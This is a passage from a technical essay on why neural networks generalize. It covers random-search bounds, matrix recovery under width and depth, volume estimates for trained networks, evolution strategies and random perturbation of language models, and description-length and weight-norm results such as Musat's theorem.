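In a deeper network, an extra unit must send zero to every copied unit in the next layer, which takes several zero weights. Buzaglo and colleagues also consider a design in which each unit multiplies its sum by an adjustable scale. A zero scale and a zero threshold then switch off an extra unit, whatever its other weights are. If d_l is the student's width in layer l, and a star marks the teacher's width, the bounds are

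- ln(1/p) ≤ Σ_l (d*_l · d_(l−1) + d*_l) · ln Q for the plain design;
- ln(1/p) ≤ Σ_l (d*_l · d*_(l−1) + 2d_l) · ln Q with scales.

Each sum is the number of parameters that must have particular values. The table gives these numbers for a network with 20 inputs, three hidden layers and one output, where the teacher has 10 units in each hidden layer.

| Units per hidden layer | All parameters, plain | Fixed parameters, plain | Fixed parameters, with scales |
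|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the teacher) | 441 | 441 | 472 |
| 100 | 22,401 | 2,331 | 1,012 |
| 1,000 | 2,024,001 | 21,231 | 6,412 |

Widening the student from 100 to 1,000 units multiplies its total number of parameters by 90, but the number of fixed parameters by only nine in the plain design and six with scales. With scales and 4-bit weights, about 178,000 examples are enough to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the widest student has an error rate below 10%. A bound that counted all of the student's parameters would require about 56 million examples.

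The guaranteed share still falls as the student widens. With scales, adding one unit to each hidden layer divides it by 16^6, or about 17 million. The true share may fall more slowly, because the proof counts only students that copy the teacher in one particular way. For example, a ReLU unit whose sum is never positive has no effect even if its outgoing weights are nonzero.

Nobody knows whether real tasks have teachers this narrow. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test error of two standard networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 2-bit weights, the teacher would need to have about 241,000 parameters to match ResNet18 and 159,000 to match ResNet50. Networks of that size can compute complicated functions, but the theorem requires a teacher that makes no errors, and no known network achieves that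 even on MNIST. The theorem also covers only two labels, while ImageNet has a thousand, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. Buzaglo and colleagues allow for an imperfect teacher, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) covers networks with binary weights when some training labels are wrong. Random fits to such data show "tempered" overfitting, meaning the wrong labels increase the error on new cases but don't make the predictions useless. For continuous weights, Buzaglo and colleagues prove a theorem for networks with one hidden layer, but it requires the examples to lie far enough from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch on or off. When they generated inputs from a Gaussian, this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision,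 so the bound was no better than the one for weights that take Q values.

### Recovering a matrix from too few measurements

In a simpler model, Alexander and colleagues prove that widening the network can eliminate Guess and Check's ability to generalize. The task is to recover a matrix, or table of numbers, from incomplete information. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 and an unknown number in its second. Any number fits the known entries, but if the matrix has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row, the missing number must be 6.

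Low rank is a form of simplicity. A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 entries, but nine numbers can specify one of rank one. In the general task, each measurement multiplies every entry by a known number and adds up the products. The learner receives fewer measurements than there are entries, so infinitely many matrices fit. Alexander and colleagues test the learner on measurements orthogonal to the training ones. The training results alone do not restrict the answers to these, so the learner can do well only if it favours the right kind of matrix.

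The model writes its matrix as a product of weight matrices,

W = W_d · W_(d−1) · … · W_1.

This is a network of depth d whose layers only multiply and add. Its width k, the number of units in each layer between the input and the output, is large enough for the model to produce any matrix of the required size. Some versions also apply a nonlinear function such as tanh between layers.

### Greater width removes the preference for low rank

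The first theorem concerns Guess and Check with a fixed threshold for the training error. As the width k grows, the chance that a fit also has a low error on new measurements approaches the chance for a single draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference is at most a constant divided by √k. The theorem applies if the function between layers is antisymmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. This includes tanh, sine and networks with no function between layers, but not ReLU.

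The 2 × 2 example shows why width has this effect. A two-layer model of width one multiplies a column of two numbers by a row of two numbers. Every matrix it produces has rank one, so a fit to 1, 2 and 3 must give 6 as the fourth entry. A model of width k adds k such products. When k is large, the random terms make the four entries nearly independent Gaussian numbers, and knowing three of them gives almost no information about the fourth. The wide model then behaves like a lookup table and learns nothing from uniform search, for the same reason as in the example with nineteen numbers.

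Gradient descent does not have this problem. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues showing that gradient descent recovers the matrix to within a small error in a two-layer model with no activation function between the layers, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Together, the two theorems establish a case in which gradient descent is better than a typical fit. However, the guarantee for gradient descent requires very small starting weights, with a variance of about 10^-27 or less for a width of 100, ignoring constants.

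### Greater depth strengthens it

The second theorem shows that depth has the opposite effect. It assumes that the true matrix has rank one, that there is no nonlinear function between the layers, and that the measurements give clearly different results for any two clearly different rank-one matrices. The weights are Gaussian, rescaled so that their product always has the same size. Under these conditions, the chance that a fit's error on new measurements exceeds a fixed multiple of the training threshold is at most a constant divided by the depth, so it goes to zero as layers are added.

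A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and repeated multiplication compounds the difference. If each layer stretched one direction twice as much as the next, ten layers would stretch it 1,024 times as much, and the product would be close to rank one. In a deep model, nearly every draw is therefore close to rank one. Of these matrices, only those near the true one fit the measurements, so a draw that fits is almost certainly close to the true matrix.

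Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, give the rule of thumb that a product of L random matrices of width N has a rank of roughly N/L. At width 100, the rank is about 10 with ten layers and about 1 with a hundred. Adding layers therefore reduces the typical rank and widening them increases it, although both add parameters.

They also solve the case of a single output exactly. When the width is much larger than the number of examples, the distribution of fits depends on depth × examples / width, so doubling the width has the same effect as halving the depth. A linear model with one output has one overall weight per input, so it has no rank to reduce. Depth therefore affects only the typical size of the part of these weights that the data leave undetermined, and the direction of that part remains completely random.

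### The matrix experiments

To check the theorems, Alexander and colleagues used rank-one 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements. They drew 100 million sets of weights for each width and a billion for each depth, then averaged the error of the draws that fit the measurements. They repeated this eight times with different matrices and measurements.

In two-layer models, Guess and Check got worse with width until it was no better than a single random draw, while gradient descent did well at every width. At width five, Guess and Check improved as depth increased from two to ten, until it came close to gradient descent. Both trends also appeared with tanh and with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by one fifth instead of setting them to zero. Neither theorem covers leaky ReLU. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that too few draws fit.

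The results were similar for rank-two matrices with 22 measurements, for uniform instead of Gaussian weights, and for measurements that each reveal a single entry. Depth also helped without the rescaling that the theorem assumes. However, these models are tiny. The theorems also contain unspecified constants, so they do not predict the width or depth at which the effects become strong.

### Fixed data and growing data

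The two groups' results are compatible. A two-layer model of width one can produce a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one, so the matrix is a narrow teacher. If a model of width k copies this teacher, all five weights into the copied unit and all 5k weights out of the hidden layer must have particular values. By the counting method of Buzaglo and colleagues, the guaranteed share falls by a factor of Q^5 with each added unit, and the number of examples needed rises in proportion to k. Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements below 25 while the width grows, so the guarantee soon needs more examples than the learner has.

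The test cases also differ. The bound based on p assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, while the matrix task tests the learner only on what the training measurements leave undetermined. With 25 independent measurements, only one matrix would fit exactly, so the learner would need no preference for low rank.

When the data are limited, a stable p is not enough for Guess and Check to succeed. As the matrix model widens, the volume of parameter sets that come close to the true matrix approaches a nonzero limit, which is the probability that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries comes that close. Guess and Check fails because the wrong matrices that fit the data still occupy a much larger volume.

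Depth does not always help either. Berchenko considers ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and no thresholds. If such a network is two units wide, all four weights in a layer are negative with probability 1/16. When this happens in any layer after the first, that layer and all later ones output zero for every input. At least 96% of networks with 50 layers after the first therefore always return zero. As depth increases, the share of every other function goes to zero. Alexander and colleagues rescale the weights to keep the output from vanishing, and their theorem assumes a rank-one target, the kind of matrix that depth favours.

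The image experiments do not closely match either theorem. Peleg and Hein found that extra width made no difference to guessed networks and extra depth made them worse, but extra width usually helped the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues. On the spiral task, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* reports that the most common fits became more accurate with depth. The image networks used ReLU, which the width theorem does not cover, and their tasks have no direct equivalent of rank.

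### Do more parameters favour simple solutions?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that adding parameters makes a network more flexible and strengthens its preference for simple solutions. His argument concerns flat solutions, whose weights can change in many directions without much effect on the training error. Such weights need less precision, so they take fewer bits to store. Wilson expects the volume of flat solutions to grow exponentially with the number of parameters, until good fits vastly outnumber bad ones. An optimizer would then have to be "actively adversarial" to find a bad one. He acknowledges that it is still an open question why larger models have this preference.

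The teacher construction shows how adding parameters can leave more of them free to vary. In the plain design, widening the student from 100 to 1,000 units raises the number of free parameters from about 20,000 to two million. But functions that fit the training data and are wrong elsewhere can gain free parameters too, so the outcome depends on whether they gain more than functions that generalize. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that functions that generalize dominate if a narrow teacher exists and there are enough examples for the student's width. Under those conditions, their result supports part of Wilson's view.

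The width theorem is a counterexample to the general claim. Widening the matrix model and adding layers both add parameters, but widening removes the preference for low rank, while adding layers strengthens it under the theorem's assumptions. So the number of parameters alone does not determine whether simple solutions gain volume.

One of Wilson's own examples, linear regression with more weights than data points, shows why the method of choosing a fit matters. Least squares can choose the fit with the smallest weights, and adding features can improve its predictions. A random fit drawn from a Gaussian prior equals this smallest-weight fit plus a random amount in every direction the data leave undetermined. Adding weights adds more of these directions, so a benefit that comes from choosing the smallest weights need not carry over to Guess and Check.

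Wilson's empirical evidence is mostly about trained networks. After training, larger models can take less memory to store than smaller ones, and their training error rises steeply in fewer directions in parameter space. Gradient descent produced those networks, so their simplicity does not show how much of that space similar networks fill. He also cites the Guess and Check experiments by Chiang and colleagues, which Peleg and Hein dispute.

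## How likely a trained network is to be drawn at random

The bounds on Guess and Check depend on p, the chance that one random draw computes the right function. In toy models we can find p by counting or prove a bound on it, but for a network in use we have to measure it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured how much of the parameter space around a trained network behaves like that network. For a small language model, the share is so tiny that uniform search would never reproduce the model. Random search that starts from trained weights, however, can find improvements within a few hundred draws.

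### Which parameter sets count as the same network

A random draw will practically never match a trained network's weights exactly, so the estimate needs a region of parameter sets that count as the same network. Scherlis and Belrose include every parameter set they can reach in a straight line from the trained weights while a measure of difference stays within a cutoff, and they define two such measures.

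The first is the loss on a set of labelled examples. An altered network stays in the region as long as its average loss is low, even if it gives different answers from the original. This definition is closer to the volume hypothesis, which concerns all low-loss networks.

The second is the KL divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the altered network's probabilities when the outcomes follow the original's. It needs no labels, and it is stricter because the altered network has to reproduce the original's mistakes too. Scherlis and Belrose used it in their experiments, usually with a cutoff of 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits, per prediction.

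Such a region can be infinitely large. In one set of handwritten digits, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure volume using the distribution of a network's starting weights, usually a Gaussian. The whole parameter space then has volume 1, and a region's volume is the chance that randomly drawn starting weights fall inside it.

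### Measuring outwards in random directions

With a uniform measure, the basic method works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move the weights in that direction and find the distance r at which the difference reaches the cutoff.
3. Raise r to the power n, where n is the number of parameters, and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.
4. Repeat for many directions and take the average.

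For a Gaussian, step 3 adds up the probability along the line instead.

The average is correct in principle, but most of it comes from directions that a sample is likely to miss. Take an ellipse 20 units long and 0.2 wide, with an area of 3.14. Half of all directions from its centre reach the edge within 0.14 units, and a sample of only those directions would give an area of 0.06 or less. Most of the area comes from the few directions close to the long axis. The problem gets far worse with more dimensions. In a network with 4,810 parameters, a direction that reaches 1% further counts 6 × 10^20 times as much in the average.

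Scherlis and Belrose correct for this by drawing the flatter directions more often and then dividing each result by a factor that keeps the average right. If they knew the axes of the ellipse, every draw would give the exact area. For a network, they use the recent size of each weight's gradients, which is tracked by Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. A weight with small gradients can probably move further before the network's behaviour changes. The correction raised the estimates so much that taking more uncorrected samples would probably not have produced the same increase.

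### A one followed by 360 million zeros

Scherlis and Belrose tested a network with 4,810 parameters that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier called ConvNeXt Atto with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million. For Pythia, they estimate the chance that a random draw behaves like the trained model as about

1 in 10^360,000,000.

For ConvNeXt, the exponent is in the millions.

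Guess and Check would therefore need about 10^360,000,000 draws to find Pythia's behaviour. Printed at 3,000 digits a page, that number would fill 120,000 pages. At a billion draws per second, the search would still take about 10^359,999,991 seconds.

A looser cutoff does not help much. The volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so allowing 100 times as much divergence would remove about 31 million zeros and leave 329 million.

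The estimate is probably too low. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m, but underestimates have no such limit, and Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close the estimate is to the true volume. The region also leaves out copies of the network elsewhere in parameter space, such as those with the hidden units in a different order. This omission is minor because a layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 orderings, so counting them all would remove only 2,568 zeros from the odds against drawing the network.

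Testing on a small sample of text could have the opposite effect and make the estimated region too large. Scherlis and Belrose compared Pythia with its altered versions on 20 passages containing 10,926 tokens. Some parameter sets in the region may behave differently on other text, and a broader test would exclude them.

### Volume as description length

Suppose two people share an endless list of random parameter sets, drawn from the distribution of starting weights. One can describe a trained network to the other, to within the cutoff, by giving the position of the first parameter set on the list that falls in the network's region. If the region has volume p, that position is about 1/p on average, and writing it down takes about log2(1/p) bits, so a network with a larger volume has a shorter description.

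Scherlis and Belrose reach a similar result with a more efficient coding argument. Describing the training data as well adds the network's total loss on the data, in bits, to the network's own description length. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest sum, and some training methods try to minimize it directly. If two networks fit the data equally well, the one with the larger volume should generalize better.

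For Pythia, log2(1/p) is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. A plain copy of the weights would take only 992 million bits, at 32 bits each. Either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or the distribution of starting weights is a poor code for weights that training has moved far from their starting values. I would therefore trust the method more for comparing networks of the same design than for estimating the absolute number of bits.

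### How volume changes with training

The volume shrank as the networks trained. Pythia's volume fell sharply at first and then declined smoothly, which fits the idea that a network takes more bits to describe as it learns.

Scherlis and Belrose tested how poor generalization affects volume by training a "poisoned" ConvNeXt. They added a loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images, so the network fit the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones. It ended with a smaller volume than the normal network, as they had predicted. For about the first 30,000 steps its volume was larger, apparently because the extra term slowed its learning. The final difference also appeared when they measured volume on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behave alike.

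A network with a small volume can still generalize well. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) used the uncorrected method and the loss definition to compare networks trained on different amounts of data. Adding images to the training set made the volume smaller, whether the labels were wrong or correct. On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images had a test accuracy of 67.5%, and one trained on all 60,000 had 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, but the more accurate network had the smaller volume when Fan and colleagues measured it on those images alone. Gradient descent never finds such a network from 60 images, they argue, because its region is too small.

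They also measured volume during grokking, in a network that learned modular arithmetic. Its volume shrank steadily while its accuracy on new cases rose. Fan and colleagues point out that complexity falls during grokking in compression experiments, so the description length implied by volume can rise while other measures of description length fall. Volume seems to be informative mainly for comparing networks that learned from the same amount of correct data.

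### One good network or any good network

The figure for Pythia is the chance of drawing one particular network's behaviour, but any good network would suffice for learning. Pakman and colleagues make this distinction by defining the volume hypothesis in terms of the total volume of all fits that generalize well, rather than the size of the region around one of them.

The chance of drawing any good fit can be far higher than the chance of drawing one particular fit. In the linear unit with 100 weights, finding one particular fit takes about 2^800 draws, but finding any fit takes only about 2^30. Nobody knows how many separate regions contain good language models, and the published estimate puts no upper limit on the number. If there were, as a guess, 10^100,000,000 regions the size of Pythia's, the chance of landing in any of them would be 1 in 10^260,000,000, which is still far too small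 for random search to succeed.

The same uncertainty affects the results of Fan and colleagues. In two of their tasks, gradient descent ended in regions smaller than others that also fit the data. They suggest there may be so many of these small regions that together they fill more space than the large ones.

Gan and Isola tried random search on untrained language models, with 3,000 draws for each. Accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. This shows only that good networks are rarer than about one in a few thousand, which was already expected.

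### Random changes to trained weights

Useful parameter sets are far more common around the weights of a trained language model, especially a large one. Gan and Isola counted how many of 500 noisy variants of each Qwen2.5 model did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Most variants that were good at one task were not especially good at others.

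If noise changed some answers at random without affecting the model's ability, about half of the variants would still do at least as well as the original model, so larger gains are better evidence. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) measured larger gains for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, using noise a tenth as large and 3,000 variants in each of three runs.

| Gain over the original model | Countdown | GSM8K |
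|---|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 30.9% | 22.2% |
| At least 2 points | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| At least 3 points | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| At least 5 points | 0.43% | 0.13% |

To gain five points, Guess and Check would need about 230 draws on Countdown and 770 on GSM8K.

Some of these gains probably come from luck with the particular questions used. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, checked for this with 18 language models. They made 300 variants of each, kept the 20 that did best on one set of GSM8K questions, and tested those on another set. On average, only a fifth of the selected variants still beat the original model, and for six of the models, none did.

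In Gan and Isola's method, a vote among the best 50 variants gave much larger gains. But Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar results without changing any weights. They kept the same selection and voting, but gave each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others by adding noise to the scores from which the model picks its next token. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model from 63.3% to 81.3%, while the same number of variants with noise in the weights reached 74.7%. With 5,000 variants, the two methods showed no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

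The success of voting is therefore poor evidence that trained weights are surrounded by better ones. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that better weights are nearby, and voting can't explain the results in the table above, which are for single variants. But the improvement may be fairly shallow. When Gan and Isola broke down the result of one vote on GSM8K, 19.0% of the questions counted as newly correct only because the answer was now in the right format, and 12.3% because the model had corrected a wrong answer.

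Gröger and colleagues offer an explanation for why random changes help at all. They trained one list of numbers per layer and added it to the network's internal values, the same for every input. This raised average accuracy over 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method that trains low-rank changes to the weight matrices, reached 74.5% with about a hundred times as many parameters. So the trained model already had most of the ability the tasks required, and needed only a shift in roughly the right direction. For nine other behaviours, such as answering in a given language, they measured how far the shift could vary and still work. Random noise was most successful at producing the behaviours that tolerated the most variation, and never produced those that tolerated the least.

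### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, the kind of search that found coefficients for the octopus arm, can also work directly on a language model's weights. They make N noisy copies of the current weights w, score each one, and update the weights by

w′ = w + (α/N) · Σ r_i ε_i,

where ε_i is the noise in copy i, α is a step size, and r_i is the copy's score relative to the others. Copies that score above average pull the weights towards them, and copies below average push them away. The next round starts from w′, so the search follows a path, unlike Guess and Check.

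Researchers long assumed evolution strategies would need thousands of copies of a large network per round. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports good results using 30 copies for models with billions of weights, often competitive with reinforcement learning. A later paper on the method, *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), credits this result with overturning the assumption.

Yoshihara and Hamade compared evolution strategies with independent draws, giving each method 3,000 variants. They scaled the noise in the independent draws to suit each part of the network.

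| Method | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies, 100 rounds of 30 | 35.7% | 73.1% |
| Best single independent draw | 16.2% | 64.4% |
| Vote of the best 25 independent draws | 38.4% | 74.5% |

The vote does slightly better than evolution strategies but requires running 25 models for every answer. If the learner must return one parameter set, following a path is clearly better, even in a region where improvements are common.

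Starting from trained weights also matters for evolution strategies. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that training a language model from scratch with evolution strategies needs very large populations.

### Searching activations instead of weights

In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) take Solomonoff's method as their ideal and would like to collect many models that fit the data, then choose among them with a prior. They consider parameter space far too large for this, so they propose searching over activations, the values that a network's layers pass on when it processes an input.

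Their image network has three blocks of layers. For each training image, the search starts with an untrained network and makes many noisy versions of the first block's output. It keeps the versions that bring the network's final output closest to the correct label, averages pairs of them, adds new noise and repeats. It then fixes the best version and moves on to the next block. Once every training image has a set of good activations, gradient descent trains the weights to produce them.

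The search space is small only because each image has its own search. One image has 72,448 activations at the three blocks, but the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have 3.6 billion in total. The search also uses the correct label of every image, so finding activations that lead to that label is no evidence of generalization. Generalization depends on whether the network can learn one rule that produces suitable activations for new images too.

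Networks trained this way came close to the accuracy of ordinary gradient descent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although they needed three times as many layers per block as the network used in the search. Vegesna and Dahal also had to smooth the noisy activations so that neighbouring positions in an image had similar values, a step they describe as crucial for making the activations learnable. So even in the smaller space, the search had to favour regular patterns over arbitrary ones that fit the labels.

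## Training for short descriptions and small weights

Gradient descent can use an Occam prior without random sampling by minimizing the training error plus a penalty for complexity. It is hard to find a penalty that measures complexity well and also has a gradient it can follow.

### The two-part formula

The total that the minimum description length principle minimizes is the length of a two-part message. The sender first sends a trained model, then the corrections that a receiver with the same inputs needs to recover the labels. If h is a parameter set with prior probability P(h), the message takes

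L(h) = log2(1/P(h)) + log2(1/p(labels | inputs, h)) bits.

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second is the number needed to describe the data given the model, which for a classifier is the usual training loss measured in bits. Minimizing the sum gives the most probable parameter set given the data. Under a uniform prior, the first term is the same for every parameter set, so the minimum depends only on the fit to the data. Under Solomonoff's prior, the first term is roughly K(h), the Kolmogorov complexity of the model.

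Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, report such totals for small recurrent networks. In one task, the network predicts the next symbol in strings of matched parentheses and brackets, such as ([])(). The table gives the bits for three networks.

| Network | Model | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect solution, known in advance | 579 | 2,121.5 | 2,700.5 |
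| Evolved for the smallest total | 327 | 2,130.3 | 2,457.3 |
| Evolved for fit alone, with a size limit | 1,757 | 1,992.9 | 3,749.9 |

The network in the second row fits the training strings 8.8 bits worse than the perfect solution, but it has the best total because its own description is 252 bits shorter. The network evolved for fit alone fits the training strings best but has the worst total. Its loss on new strings is 12.5% above the theoretical minimum, compared with 2.0% for the second-row network.

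The model with the smallest total description length is still not the correct one. The description of the data gets longer as the number of strings grows, while the description of the model stays the same length. If the perfect solution's advantage in fit grew in proportion to the number of strings, it would have the smaller total once there were about 29 times as many strings.

### Weight decay as a code for the weights

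In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, showed that a standard training trick already has this form. Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the training error, so every update also shrinks each weight by a small fraction. If the sender and receiver agree to code the weights with a Gaussian centred on zero, a weight w costs

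w²/(2σ²) + a constant

in units of log2(e), or about 1.44 bits, where σ is the Gaussian's standard deviation. With σ = 1, a weight of 2 costs 2.9 bits more than a weight of 0, and a weight of 4 costs 11.5 bits more. Weight decay is therefore an Occam prior in which "simple" means "made of small numbers".

This code wastes bits because it sends every weight with the same high precision. Hinton and van Camp replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution and trained its mean and standard deviation. The number of bits needed to send a weight is then the KL divergence between its distribution and the agreed Gaussian. A distribution identical to the agreed Gaussian takes no bits, while one with the same mean and a sixteenth of the standard deviation takes 3.3 bits. Wide distributions save bits but make the predictions noisier, and training balances the two.

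They used the method to train a network of 521 weights on 105 peptide molecules. They replaced the single Gaussian with an adjustable mixture of five, so that weights clustered around a few values would take fewer bits to describe. On new molecules, the squared error was 28.6% of the error from guessing the average, compared with 96.7% with no penalty and 31.7% with carefully tuned weight decay.

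However, the shortest description they found was of a different network, which had nearly all its weights equal and did no better than guessing the average. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding weights. To get the better network instead, they had to count only 5% of the weights' description length at the start of training and gradually raise that share.

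### Flat minima

A year later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* proposed measuring a network's complexity only by how precisely its weights must be specified. If a weight can move by Δw in either direction without raising the error above a tolerable level, specifying it takes about log2(1/Δw) bits, plus a constant. A weight that can move by 0.25 therefore takes about 8 fewer bits than one that can move by only 0.001. Their method searches for weights that fit the data and sit in the middle of a large box of weight values that all keep the error tolerable.

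In one test, networks learned to classify points from 200 noisy examples. The lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. In ten comparisons, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this limit, while the search for flat minima ended at most 0.25 points above it.

One weakness of this measure is that rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function. If w1 in f(x) = w2·w1·x becomes ten times larger and w2 ten times smaller, w2 can move only a tenth as far before the error becomes too large. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) recounts this 2017 objection and responds by measuring how far the predictions move instead of how far the weights do. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) adds that the classical theory linking flatness to description length assumes a one-to-one map from parameters to predictions,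 which neural networks do not have. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues against any general preference for flatness, because how sharp a good solution should be depends on how complex the learned function is.

### Musat's theorem on small weights

Weight decay penalizes the size of a network's weights. Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks this size is closely related to program length.

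The theorem concerns looped networks, which repeatedly apply the same layers to their own output until one of their values signals a stop. Such a network can run any program. Musat uses a looped transformer whose memory is the growing text it works on. The weights have fixed precision, meaning they come from a finite set in which the smallest nonzero magnitude is δ.

For a whole network, let S be the sum of |w|^p over all its weights, where p is at least 1. With p = 2, S is the weight decay penalty. For a function f, let S(f) be the smallest S of any looped network that computes it. The theorem states that

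S(f) ~ δ^p · K(f) / log2 K(f),

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Every nonzero weight adds at least δ^p to S, so dividing S(f) by δ^p gives the approximate number of nonzero weights, if almost all of them have the smallest size.

The weights need fixed precision. If they could have any number of digits, a single weight between 0 and 1 could encode an entire program in them, and the weight's size would not indicate the program's length.

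**From a network to a program.** One half of the proof shows that a small S implies a short program:

1. Take a network with W nonzero weights and remove the units that receive no input. At most about W units remain.
2. For each remaining unit, list the units that feed it. Naming one of W units takes about log2 W bits.
3. Add the value of each nonzero weight. The values take a number of bits that is at most proportional to S.
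4. Add a fixed program that reads the list and runs the network.

The result is a program for f, so K(f) is at most about W log2 W plus a term proportional to S. A network with very few nonzero weights therefore cannot compute a function with a large K.

**From a program to a network.** The other half stores a program in the positions of the network's nonzero weights. Suppose ten weights in a 100 × 100 grid equal δ and the rest are zero. There are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to place the ten, so their positions can store 111 bits, or about 11 bits per nonzero weight. Storing the program in the signs of the weights would take one nonzero weight per bit. A larger grid with a smaller fraction of nonzero weights stores even more bits per nonzero weight.

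The network also needs a small circuit that reads the grid one entry at a time and a fixed set of weights that interprets the result as a program and runs it. The reading circuit for a b × b grid of weights needs at most 11b + 10 additional nonzero weights. Musat lets the grid grow at a rate that makes the reading circuit's size negligible for very long programs, while each weight in the grid stores close to log2 K bits.

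### A function of a million bits

For K(f) = 1,000,000, log2 K(f) is 19.9, so the formula gives 1,000,000 / 19.9, or about 50,000 nonzero weights. Each weight accounts for about 20 bits. If δ is 1/16 and p is 2, the weight decay penalty S is about 196.

The theorem is exact only in the limit, and a million bits is still some way from it. Listing the positions of 50,000 weights takes 15.6 bits each, or 780,000 bits, so the remaining 220,000 must come from the values and other overhead. Going from bits to weights, a grid that stores a million bits in 50,000 weights would have about 136,000 rows and as many columns, and its reader could need 1.5 million weights. A much smaller grid, with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, is close to the best size. It needs about 117,000 nonzero weights, and its reader needs up to 44,000. Musat's construction therefore takes about three times as many weights as the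 formula suggests, not counting the interpreter, though a more efficient reader might need fewer.

Even so, the contrast with uniform search is enormous. If the 50,000 weights are placed in a network with a billion 8-bit weights and the rest are zero, a program of about a million bits can print the whole 8-billion-bit parameter set. By the counting bound, fewer than one uniform draw in 2^7,998,000,000 is this simple. A learner that actually minimized S would find a simple parameter set, and since the network's formula is short, the function the network computes would be simple too.

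Musat also connects the theorem to the two-part formula. Suppose a learner minimizes the code length of the data plus λ times S, with λ set so that each weight of size δ adds log2 C bits, where C is the smallest possible two-part total. As the task becomes more complex, the ratio of the learner's total to C tends to 1. C isn't known in advance, but a rough estimate is enough. If C is a million and the estimate is two million, each weight of size δ adds 20.9 bits instead of 19.9.

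If a network fits n independent examples perfectly and its W nonzero weights all have size δ, its error rate on new cases is also guaranteed to be at most about W log2 W / n, plus smaller terms. The total number of weights does not appear in this bound. With 50,000 nonzero weights, the leading term falls below 10% at about 7.8 million examples.

All of this concerns the smallest possible S, which no algorithm can find for every function, just as no algorithm can compute K for every string. The theorem also doesn't account for running time, so a network with the smallest S may have to loop for an extremely long time. Levin search avoids this problem by counting running time as well as length.

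### Why drawing random weights may not work

The November 2026 version of Musat's paper gives a partly negative result on whether a Gaussian prior over weights acts like Solomonoff's prior over programs. This result replaces an earlier version's claim that it does, up to a polynomial factor, as one might expect if small weights correspond to short programs.

It considers looped networks whose weights are independent draws from one distribution, which may change as the network grows. Let d be the number of weights and μ the average number that are not zero. As d goes to infinity, there are two cases:

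- **μ also goes to infinity.** The chance that S is below any fixed limit goes to zero. For example, if each of a billion weights is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, about 667 million are nonzero on average. The chance of getting fewer than half that many is at most 6 in a billion.
- **μ stays finite.** Almost every network never outputs anything, whatever its input. To produce output, some internal value must both receive a signal through a nonzero weight and pass it on to the output through another. When nonzero weights are this thinly scattered, they hardly ever meet. The chance that a network outputs anything or halts is at most 2μ²/d, or one in 200 for a trillion weights of which 50,000 are nonzero on average.

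Minimizing S avoids this dilemma because it can choose where the few nonzero weights go. Independent draws cannot coordinate them.

Turning S(f) itself into a prior also causes a problem. If each function gets a weight of β^(−S(f)), for some fixed β above 1, the weights don't add up to a finite total. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and the weight of each falls only exponentially in K / log2 K. With δ = 1 and β = 2, the functions with K near a million would have a combined weight of about 2^950,000. With a larger β, the same problem appears at larger K.

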